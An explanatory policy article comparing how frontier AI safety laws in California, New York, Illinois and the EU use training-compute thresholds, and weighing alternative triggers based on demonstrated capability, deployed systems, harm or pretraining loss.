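# Regulating AI by deployed system or demonstrated capability instead of training compute

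## What do AI safety laws attach to now, and what are the alternatives?

Frontier AI laws regulate the most capable general-purpose AI models to reduce the risk of very large harms, such as a biological weapon made with a model's help, a major cyberattack, or an AI that escapes its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such laws since 2025, and the European Union's AI Act contains similar rules. Under all of them, whether a model is covered depends mainly on how much computation was used to train it. Critics think it should depend instead on what the model can do, how people have set it up and put it to use, or how much damage it could cause.

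### Models, systems and training compute

Claude Code, a programming assistant from the AI company Anthropic, illustrates the difference between a model and a system. The model is Claude, a neural network made up of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training has adjusted so that inputs lead to useful outputs. Without tools, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, "Claude can only respond with text". Claude Code is the software around the model, which engineers call a harness or, more generally, scaffolding. It gives the model access to a project's files and tools for editing them, running commands and searching the web. When a user asks for a fix to failing tests, the assistant works in a loop, running the tests, reading the errors, finding and editing the relevant files, and running the tests again.

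Permissions are part of the system too. In one mode, the assistant asks the user before every file edit and shell command. In another, a separate classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones. In a third, the assistant only writes a plan. The user can undo file edits, but not actions on remote databases. These settings don't change the model's weights, so two customers can run very different systems on the same model. A customer can also switch models with one command and leave the rest of the system as it was.

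The company that builds the system may not have trained the model. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers many Claude models, which run on the servers of Amazon, Anthropic and Google, according to GitHub's *Model hosting*. For these models, GitHub is an integrator, a company that builds a system from models that others trained. But the model's developer may still run some of the product's safeguards. For one of the models, Claude Fable 5, Anthropic retains prompts and outputs so that it can run classifiers that detect harmful use.

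*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents. It found 83 definitions of an AI system and related terms but only 43 of an AI model, many of which described a model merely as part of a system. For today's neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and architecture (the structure in which the parameters are arranged), while a system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. Under this proposal, as under the EU AI Act, a model is never a system by itself.

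The boundary between a model and the app built on it has already affected legal decisions. In a Chinese case over AlienChat, a chatbot app that produced obscene material, the court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model, because components of the app had drawn out that material. Italy's data protection authority faced the opposite problem in 2023. It banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. Sun and colleagues point out that these remedies changed the service, but the data may have remained in the model.

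Training compute is a property of the model alone, so the tools, permissions and safeguards that a company later puts around the model don't change it. It is the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, however fast they are performed. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. The figure in the American laws is 10^26 operations, or a one followed by 26 zeros.

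### Trigger, object and bearer

An AI safety law has to settle three matters that public debate often conflates. The trigger is the fact that brings a model, system or company under the law. The object of the duty is what someone must test, document or make safe. The bearer is the person or company that must do that work and face the penalty for failing.

In some fields the trigger, the object and the bearer all involve the same entity. A US bank with at least $250 billion in assets comes under closer scrutiny from the Federal Reserve, so the company's size is the trigger, and the company is both the object and the bearer of the burden. AI law doesn't have to work this way. A legislature could use training compute as the trigger and still require tests of the finished product with its tools attached. It could also let a dangerous test result trigger duties for the integrator as well as the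 developer. People who want to "regulate systems instead of models" may therefore want a new trigger, a new object or a new bearer, and these have different drawbacks.

Training compute triggers all three existing state laws, but the duties they impose also concern capability, use and harm. Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, which the laws define by a scale of death and damage. The framework must explain which thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities, and how it manages risks from using its own models internally.

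### Where current law draws its lines

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer.

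Anyone who has trained such a model, or has begun to, is a frontier developer. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a basic transparency report when it releases a new model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also publish and follow a framework, summarise their risk assessments in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use. A start-up that trains a model above the compute threshold before it has much revenue therefore has only the basic duties, while a company with high revenue has none of these duties if it trains no model above the threshold.

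New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally defined a large developer by compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected in a memorandum that it would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed amendments on 27 March 2026, which take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments replaced the compute test with California's revenue threshold, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. They also removed a $100 million minimum for the cost of compute, and coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. The definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now match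 California's almost word for word, and the act applies to frontier models that are developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements begin a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws together as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. A bipartisan draft in the US House, the Great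 American AI Act, uses the same compute threshold. The EU threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations, and models that reach it are presumed to pose systemic risk, though a developer may try to rebut this.

In all three states, the duties fall on the frontier developer. A company does not become one by building an agent from another firm's model, however capable the agent is. Sexton concludes that model-level rules will not cover agentic systems such as OpenAI's Codex. That is right about who owes duties for the product, but it would be wrong if it meant that the laws do not cover what models do through other software. The laws exclude harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software only where the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". If a developer's model helped cause a catastrophe while running inside another company's agent, the developer would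 still have to report the incident.

The laws also use key terms differently. In the three state laws, to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party, so the developer deploys it. In the EU AI Act, a deployer is someone who uses an AI system, such as a hospital with a diagnostic tool. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that the EU wording could even cover a developer that uses its own system in-house. California and New York also define an "artificial intelligence model" as a kind of "machine-based system" whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. That is very close to the definition of an AI *system* that Sun and colleagues adapt from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation. The compute threshold does not depend on that wording, but a rule that set different duties for systems and models would need a definition that better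 separates the two.

### The veto of SB 1047

The American dispute over what should trigger AI safety laws goes back to SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in 2024. The bill would have applied to models whose training took 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. It would also have covered derivatives on which a third party had spent $10 million or more, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. It would have required safeguards against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee frontier models. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) described the key question as whether the threshold should rest on the cost and amount of computation, or whether the state should evaluate "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors".

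The message contains two objections to the bill, and they lead to different laws. The first is that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones, so a law that covered only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. The natural remedy is a trigger based on what a model can do, whatever its size. The second objection is that the bill took no account of whether a system operates in a high-risk environment, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, and so would burden "even the most basic functions" of a large system. A trigger based on use would address this, but it would do little about a small model that can design pathogens and that nobody has yet put into a high-risk setting.

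In the message, Newsom also agreed with the bill's author that California could not "wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, so a law that applied only after people had died would not have satisfied him either.

A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26 threshold. The main change to the trigger was that developer revenue replaced training cost, and it now separates light duties from heavy ones. The duties changed far more. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish and report information and to follow their own frameworks. This makes the second objection less pressing, because a transparency report is a small burden even if the model turns out to be harmless. The first objection still applies. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that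 further legislation may then be necessary.

### What makes a good threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), an expert report that Newsom had requested, came out between the veto and the new law. It defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that gives more regulatory scrutiny to whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity. It sorts the available quantities into four families, each with a precedent in other law.

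Developer-level thresholds use facts about the company, such as its number of employees. US workplace safety rules, for example, excuse businesses with ten or fewer employees from keeping certain injury logs. Cost-level thresholds use what went into the model, such as training compute. Model-level thresholds use properties of the finished model, such as its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. Consumer law similarly sets a limit, checked by laboratory tests, for lead in children's products. Impact-level thresholds use what happens after release, including how many people rely on a model and for what. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts extra duties on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

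The report's starting rule is that the threshold should match the purpose of the law. If legislators want to prevent misuse of a dangerous ability, they should look first at tests of that ability. If they worry about disruption from wide adoption, they should look at adoption. Three practical criteria then complicate the choice:

- **Determination time** is the moment at which anyone can first measure the quantity. A developer can estimate compute before training, but it can have test results only once there is a model to test, and evidence of impact only after release. A duty to handle training data in a certain way makes little sense if the company learns that the law covers it a year after training ended.
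- **Measurability** covers both how hard the measurement is and whether people agree on how to do it.
- **External verifiability** means that someone other than the regulated company can check the result. The report cites an earlier New York rule on AI as a warning: where companies decide alone whether they are in scope, few may find that they are.

No candidate does well on every criterion. The quantities most closely tied to actual danger tend to be available late and hard to measure. Compute can be counted early, but it is only a proxy for danger. Neither kind of measure is clearly easier to verify. Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders can repeat a risk evaluation, whereas checking compute may require monitoring the computers themselves, but they also count verification by the computers' operators among compute's strengths.

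They conclude that compute should not be the only metric and may work best as a cheap first filter. They call thresholds based on risk evaluations and observed impact promising, but it is unclear which evaluations regulators can trust, and developers may not know how people use their models, especially when anyone can download them. They are more wary of generic company-level measures such as head count, because small firms can build very influential models. Most of all, they want a mechanism for replacing the metric as well as adjusting the threshold. More than 60 people and organisations commented on the draft. Some thought it too critical of compute thresholds and others thought it not critical enough, but all who discussed the thresholds acknowledged significant flaws in them.

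SB 53 follows this advice in part. Its revenue threshold is a company-level measure, but it applies only to developers that already meet the compute threshold, so it does not cover large firms that merely experiment with AI. By 1 January 2027, and annually after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It must consider how early a developer can know that it is covered, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These considerations are close to the report's three criteria. However, the department must keep the definitions focused on developers and models "at the frontier", and only the legislature can act on its advice.

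Maldonado goes further in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. She proposes that Congress direct a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities and keep it current. She would leave rules about use to separate statutes, such as Colorado's law on automated decisions, which already attaches to how people use a system rather than how a developer built it.

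The four candidate triggers compare as follows. "Harm" has two entries because a law can refer to either predicted damage or damage that has happened.

| Trigger | Quantity measured | When it becomes known | Who can know it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Total arithmetic operations in training, including later fine-tuning | As an estimate before training; as a final count afterwards | The developer; operators of the computing facilities |
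| Capability | Results on tests of a dangerous ability | After training, often before release; again after major changes | The developer; outside evaluators with access |
| Deployed system or use | Tools, permissions and safeguards around the model; setting, purpose and number of users | Once an integrator has built the system or a deployer has begun to use it | The integrator and deployer; the developer if it runs the service |
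| Harm | Deaths, injuries and damage, forecast or actual | Forecast: before release, as an estimate. Actual: after an incident | Forecast: mainly the developer. Actual: also victims, investigators and courts |

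## How well does training compute pick out dangerous AI?

Legislators chose training compute as the trigger because developers can count it early and cheaply, and because models trained with more compute have usually been more capable. The first reason still holds, but compute has become a weaker indicator of capability. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the American state laws.

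### The case for compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the standard defence of using compute to identify dangerous AI. The argument starts from scaling laws, the regularities researchers have found between a model's training compute and how well it predicts text. Better prediction tends to bring wider abilities, some of which, such as automated hacking, can do harm as well as good. More capable models also attract more users, so a failure harms more people. Training compute is therefore loosely correlated with risk.

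Training compute is also practical to measure and regulate. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds they run. Nvidia's A100, an older data-centre chip, can perform 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations would take about 10,000 chips a year, and longer in practice because real training runs fall short of the rated speed. A company has to plan and pay for a project of that size, so it can estimate in advance whether it will cross the threshold. The firm that rents out the chips can check the total without learning how the model works. Because more compute costs more money, a high threshold also spares companies that could never afford such a run.

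Heim and Koessler also argue that a developer who evades a compute threshold by training with less compute will get a weaker, and presumably less dangerous, model if the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. But a developer with a better algorithm can stay below the threshold without losing capability.

A month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defended compute thresholds. It argued that replacing them with direct tests for dangerous abilities would force every developer to run expensive tests on every new model. Most of those models would foreseeably be harmless, and only the largest companies could easily pay for the tests. The article also argued that companies were unlikely to hide large training runs, since they would have to spend hundreds of millions of dollars and then lie to the government, with a good chance of being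 caught.

Both sources, like Bommasani and colleagues, treat compute as a first filter to be followed by capability tests, not as a way to decide what safeguards a model needs. False alarms in a first filter do limited damage, because the developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some extra testing and paperwork. Misses are worse, because nobody has to examine a dangerous model below the line.

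### Frontier models below the line

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 training operations, some of them considerably less, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed more. AI companies usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons. McCandlish acknowledged that publishing them had a downside, but thought the matter was now too important for secrecy. The total includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

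Anthropic did not say which models it meant by "most", so the strongest ones could be above the line. In the same discussion, the commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that Mythos and Fable, the company's top models, had exceeded 10^26 operations, and that Opus 5.5 probably had too. Nesov put Opus 4.5 to 4.8 below the line, and possibly Opus 5.0. Nesov inferred this from prices and hardware. Nesov had earlier estimated 3 × 10^26 for the first Opus 4 models and lowered the figure after the disclosure, which suggests that even careful outside estimates can be far off.

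So the announcement shows that some models at the frontier of capability fell outside the state laws when they came out, but not that Anthropic's best model does. It also provides little information about other companies. McCandlish said that Anthropic cannot see its competitors' training data and believes its own training is more efficient than theirs.

One model above the 10^26 line brings a company under California's act, so if Nesov is right about Fable, Anthropic is still covered. But the act requires a transparency report at release only for new frontier models, and a Claude model below the line is not one, however capable it is, though Anthropic can publish a report voluntarily. A rival whose models all stayed below the line would have no obligations under the act, even if its models were just as capable.

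### Why less compute now goes further

The main cause is better algorithms. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined many tests into a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. They estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can reach the same capability a year later with about a sixth of the compute.

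Some critics expected progress in algorithms to undermine the threshold. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay from spring 2024, contrasted compute thresholds with the size thresholds in banking law. Banks generally want to grow, even if a larger bank faces stricter rules. AI companies would try to cut compute even without regulation because it costs money, and the threshold gives them another reason to do so. The essay cited a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 about a year later with roughly an eighteenth of the parameters. Heim and Koessler also foresaw this trend, but they expected the link between compute and risk to shift gradually. McCandlish now thinks progress may speed up further as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms.

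Distillation lets a developer give a small model much of a large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Laws differ on whether the large model's compute counts towards the small one's total. A recital in the EU AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data. New York removed distilled models from its act before the act took effect.

Reinforcement learning has changed how capable a model can become with a given amount of training compute. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pre-training, the first and longest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. But they also cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could raise a model's ability as much as using 5 to 20 times the training compute would.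 A small amount of additional compute could therefore bring a large gain in ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with heavier use of reinforcement learning and with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The timing alone can't show how much of the acceleration came from either.

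The state laws count the operations used in reinforcement learning, so a company that does a lot of it may cross the threshold as a result. But an efficient method of reinforcement learning adds few operations to the total.

Training compute doesn't include the computation a model uses when answering. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested AI agents with higher limits on this computation and reported in *More compute, more capability* that the higher limits changed both the agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they could solve. Two customers with different budgets can therefore get different abilities from the same model. Transformer suggests counting this computation as well, but that would be hard to do in advance because the customer often decides how much to use long after the developer has released the model.

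### How long a lower line would last

By the sixfold estimate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^26 / 6^*t* after *t* years, or about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year. The requirement falls tenfold when 6^*t* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln 6, or about 1.29 years. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 therefore offsets roughly 15 months of this decline.

Most of that time has already passed in California. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a little over 14 months before Anthropic's disclosure. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, a capability that took 10^26 operations then takes about 1.2 × 10^25 now. A threshold of 10^25 operations would do little more than restore the coverage the act had when Newsom signed it, and legislators would have to lower it again by early 2028.

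The result depends on how fast efficiency improves. The lower line would last 25 months if efficiency improved only threefold a year, and 12 months if it improved tenfold. The estimate is also for general capability, and the compute needed for a particular dangerous skill, such as helping with a pathogen, could fall faster or more slowly.

The number of models above any fixed compute threshold is growing. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counted xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its median projection was about 30 such models by the start of 2027 (range 10 to 80) and 235 by 2030 (range 61 to 528). Where the count falls within these ranges depends mostly on investment and on how many companies keep up with the leaders.

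The projection covers only notable models that needed a new training run, so it leaves out variants made by further training. For example, it counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model because the Chinese company DeepSeek made R1 from V3. The figures are therefore too low for a law that would count each version separately. But they also rest on outside estimates of compute, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that some of those were too high. The 2027 figure now looks less certain than the direction of the trend.

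By 2030, many models above the threshold of 10^26 operations would be ordinary for their time. In Epoch AI's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year, which would put the biggest runs of 2030 more than a thousand times above the threshold. A model just above it could still be very capable, because after three more years of sixfold annual gains in training efficiency, 10^26 operations would achieve what takes about 2 × 10^28 with today's methods.

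Whether the law should cover such a model depends on what legislators want the threshold to do. A threshold meant to track the few most advanced models, where new dangers are likely to appear first, has to rise as training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that could help someone build a weapon has to fall as algorithms improve. Heim and Koessler would consider lowering it as algorithms become more efficient, and raising it if the models it covers turn out to do little harm, if society learns to defend itself, or if the rules begin to burden many small firms. Transformer proposed raising it whenever a generation of models proves safe in testing, which works only as long as the tests find nothing. The state laws use a single number for both aims, and it can't serve both for long.

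### The dispute over 10^25

When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the law's training-compute threshold of 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers' models in a federal bill it drafted, according to IT之家. The bill would also impose heavier duties than SB 53. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine the developer and its frontier models, and a federal judge could stop a release that threatened a catastrophe, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

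David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft bill in October. He wrote that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November, he argued that a low threshold would help the companies already in the lead, because safety rules impose fixed costs that a rich laboratory can absorb more easily than a start-up or an independent developer. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) put leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

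Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure undercut that comparison. If some frontier models took less than 10^26 operations, a threshold of 10^25 is less than ten times below them. McCandlish also answered the charge of self-interest. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models and to affect it more than most other developers, which it considers appropriate. That fairly answers the suggestion that the number was chosen to hurt rivals, but it doesn't address fixed costs, because Anthropic can pay for an evaluator whether the law covers two of its models or ten.

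Sacks's word "eventually" is harder to answer. On the A100 figures above, 10^25 operations would take about 1,000 chips running at full speed for a year, and newer chips need much less time. That is already within reach of a well-funded start-up. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 by the end of 2028. Many of the developers will have duties under the EU AI Act anyway, because its threshold is already 10^25, but a company that sells only in the United States would face new duties.

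The best protection for small firms is a second test based on company size. The three state laws set one at $500 million in revenue, and Anthropic's proposal is also limited to large developers. With such a test, a low compute threshold puts little burden on a start-up until it has grown. But a small company with a very dangerous model escapes the heavier duties, which is a version of Newsom's first objection to SB 1047.

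Newsom's administration has since moved towards wider coverage. Its November 2026 recommendations call for baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow" and independent testing throughout development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Taken literally, the recommendations would apply the baseline duties wherever the compute line was set, and Sacks's complaint about fixed costs would apply more strongly to California than to Anthropic's bill.

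### Pretraining loss as an alternative

Because differences in efficiency make compute an unreliable measure, regulators could instead measure what the compute achieves, using pretraining loss. A language model reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers often express it as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss. Lower values of either mean better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8.

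In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures back to GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies use loss to pace themselves. They would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and would not pass each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. These limits would be voluntary, but a legislature could also use loss as a trigger for regulation. A developer whose better algorithms reached a given loss with a sixth of the usual compute might stay below a compute threshold, but it would still reach the loss limit.

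Anthropic's chief science officer responded by publishing the company's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Most importantly, it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further, so the two models have the same pre-training loss. A limit based on loss alone would treat them as equals, even though R1 was far better at competition mathematics.

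Loss is still informative. The Chinese outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased Anthropic model from November 2026 had both a sharply lower loss and a much higher capability score than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Large advances in pre-training do show up in what the finished model can do. A loss limit would probably catch those advances, but it would miss gains from later training or from more computation when the model is used.

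Loss also lacks some of the practical advantages of compute. Each company measures it on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two published curves are comparable, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. A developer can forecast loss before a large run but can't measure it until training is under way, and the owner of the chips can't determine it from the chips' activity. Compute therefore better fits the criteria that the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives for revising the state's definitions. A regulator could make loss comparable by scoring every model on the same secret texts, but it would need access to each model from before reinforcement learning, and the score would leave out everything the model learned afterwards.

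## How would a rule triggered by demonstrated capability work?

A capability trigger applies the law to a model because of what it can do, regardless of how much compute its developer used. Someone tests the finished model, or gathers other evidence of its abilities, and compares the result with a threshold that the legislature or a regulator has set. Such a rule would cover a Claude model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if it was as capable as a larger one. It would also count what a model learns in reinforcement learning, which pretraining loss does not measure. The hard parts are setting the threshold and getting developers to produce evidence that may put their models over it.

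### Four ways to draw the line

An absolute threshold names a dangerous ability and applies to every model that has it. For example, a law might cover any model that can give a science student serious help in making a biological weapon. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists abilities that evaluators already test for, including help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, persuasion, and autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself without human help. The threshold stays fixed as the technology improves, so more models cross it over time. That suits a law meant to keep weapons out of reach, but the burden grows, because an ability that only three companies can produce this year may be one that thirty can produce a few years later.

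A relative threshold compares a model with the best ones available. Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed the capabilities ...", and *Recital 111* repeats this wording. The threshold rises as the best models improve, which keeps the number of covered models small. But a model can fall below it simply because competitors have released better ones, even if it can still help someone make a weapon.

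The wording also leaves open how many models count as "the most advanced". Read strictly, it covers only the models tied for the lead. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to the comparison because manipulation, discrimination and false output on a large scale can come from many kinds of model. They see no clear reason to call such harms systemic only when a leading model causes them. Their objection is strong for harms that depend on how many people use a model, but weaker for abilities no model has shown before, which are likely to appear first in the most advanced models.

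A composite index turns the comparison into a number. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, worked out such an index for the European Commission's research service. They collected the scores of more than 30 models on four public tests and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. With each test result written as a fraction, the formula is:

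*S* = 2.60*m* + 3.27*g* + 2.30*h* + 1.98*c* − 5.25

Here *m* is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with ten options per question, and *g* is its result on GPQA-diamond, whose questions can take a human expert more than half an hour. *h* is its result on MATH-level-5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and *c* is its result on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. A hypothetical model with results of 70%, 50%, 70% and 90%, respectively, would score about 1.60. The study set the threshold at 0.99, the score of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so the rule would cover the hypothetical model.

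The statistics rank the models, but they can't be used to determine the score at which a model becomes dangerous. Hobbhahn and colleagues treat the choice of reference model as a question of law and policy, and leave it to the regulator. They also recommend replacing tests that have become too easy and moving the threshold every six months. They thought HumanEval might already have been too easy to separate the best models in May 2025.

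The index measures general ability, but a model with modest general ability may still be dangerous in one field. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025) therefore proposes two parallel triggers, one for high general capability and one for harmful behaviour found in targeted safety tests.

Under the fourth method, designation, an authority decides model by model whether the law should cover each one. This can deal with cases that fall outside any formula, such as a small model trained on biological sequences. But it gives developers less certainty, and the authority may treat similar models differently. Hacker and colleagues cite earlier scholarship that warned of "uneven, politically influenced designations" under the EU Act because its capability benchmarks are undefined.

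### The EU's presumption, rebuttal and designation

The EU Act combines a relative threshold, a presumption based on compute, and a power to designate models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is classed as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with suitable technical tools, or if the Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The model's developer then takes on extra duties to assess and reduce that risk.

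The EU AI Act treats training compute above 10^25 operations only as evidence that a model has high-impact capabilities, whereas the American state laws include a compute threshold in their definition of the models they cover. If a developer matched the best models in the world using 8 × 10^24 operations, the EU Act would still apply, but California's law would not, because the model would have used less than a tenth of the state's threshold.

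Under the procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52*, the developer must first notify the Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets the condition or the day the developer knows that it will. Since a company plans a large training run in advance, the second date can fall well before the model is finished. The Commission tells developers to come forward when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models.

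With the notice, the developer may try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model, "exceptionally" and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. Under the Commission's guidelines, that argument rests on the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025). If the Commission finds the arguments poorly supported, it rejects them and the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The developer has the burden of proof, so it will have little evidence to offer if it has not tested its model.

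The Commission can also bring a model under the rules by designating it, even if its developer never reported it. It can do this on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientists, and it must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act. Better Regulation's *Annex XIII Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models* lists, among others, the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, training compute, the types of input and output, and the results of capability tests. Recital 111 also mentions the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can use.

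A model's users and tools depend on how it is deployed, so a model can enter the category partly because of the systems people have built around it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model.

A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask the Commission to reassess it after six months, but only with new, detailed and objective reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of the models in the category and keep it up to date.

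The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale, and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

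### Who keeps the line up to date

Article 51 also requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. The Commission can do so by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without reopening the whole law. It has said that it could change the compute figure or introduce further thresholds.

The Commission has been slow to use this power. France and Germany pressed for a higher compute figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). An internal Commission note from early 2026 listed a review of the figure among the year's priorities but put off work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April the Commission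 had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). As of 27 July 2026, Article 51 kept the figure of 10^25 and named no benchmark. The EU therefore has a capability threshold in law, but compute is the only part of it with a set figure.

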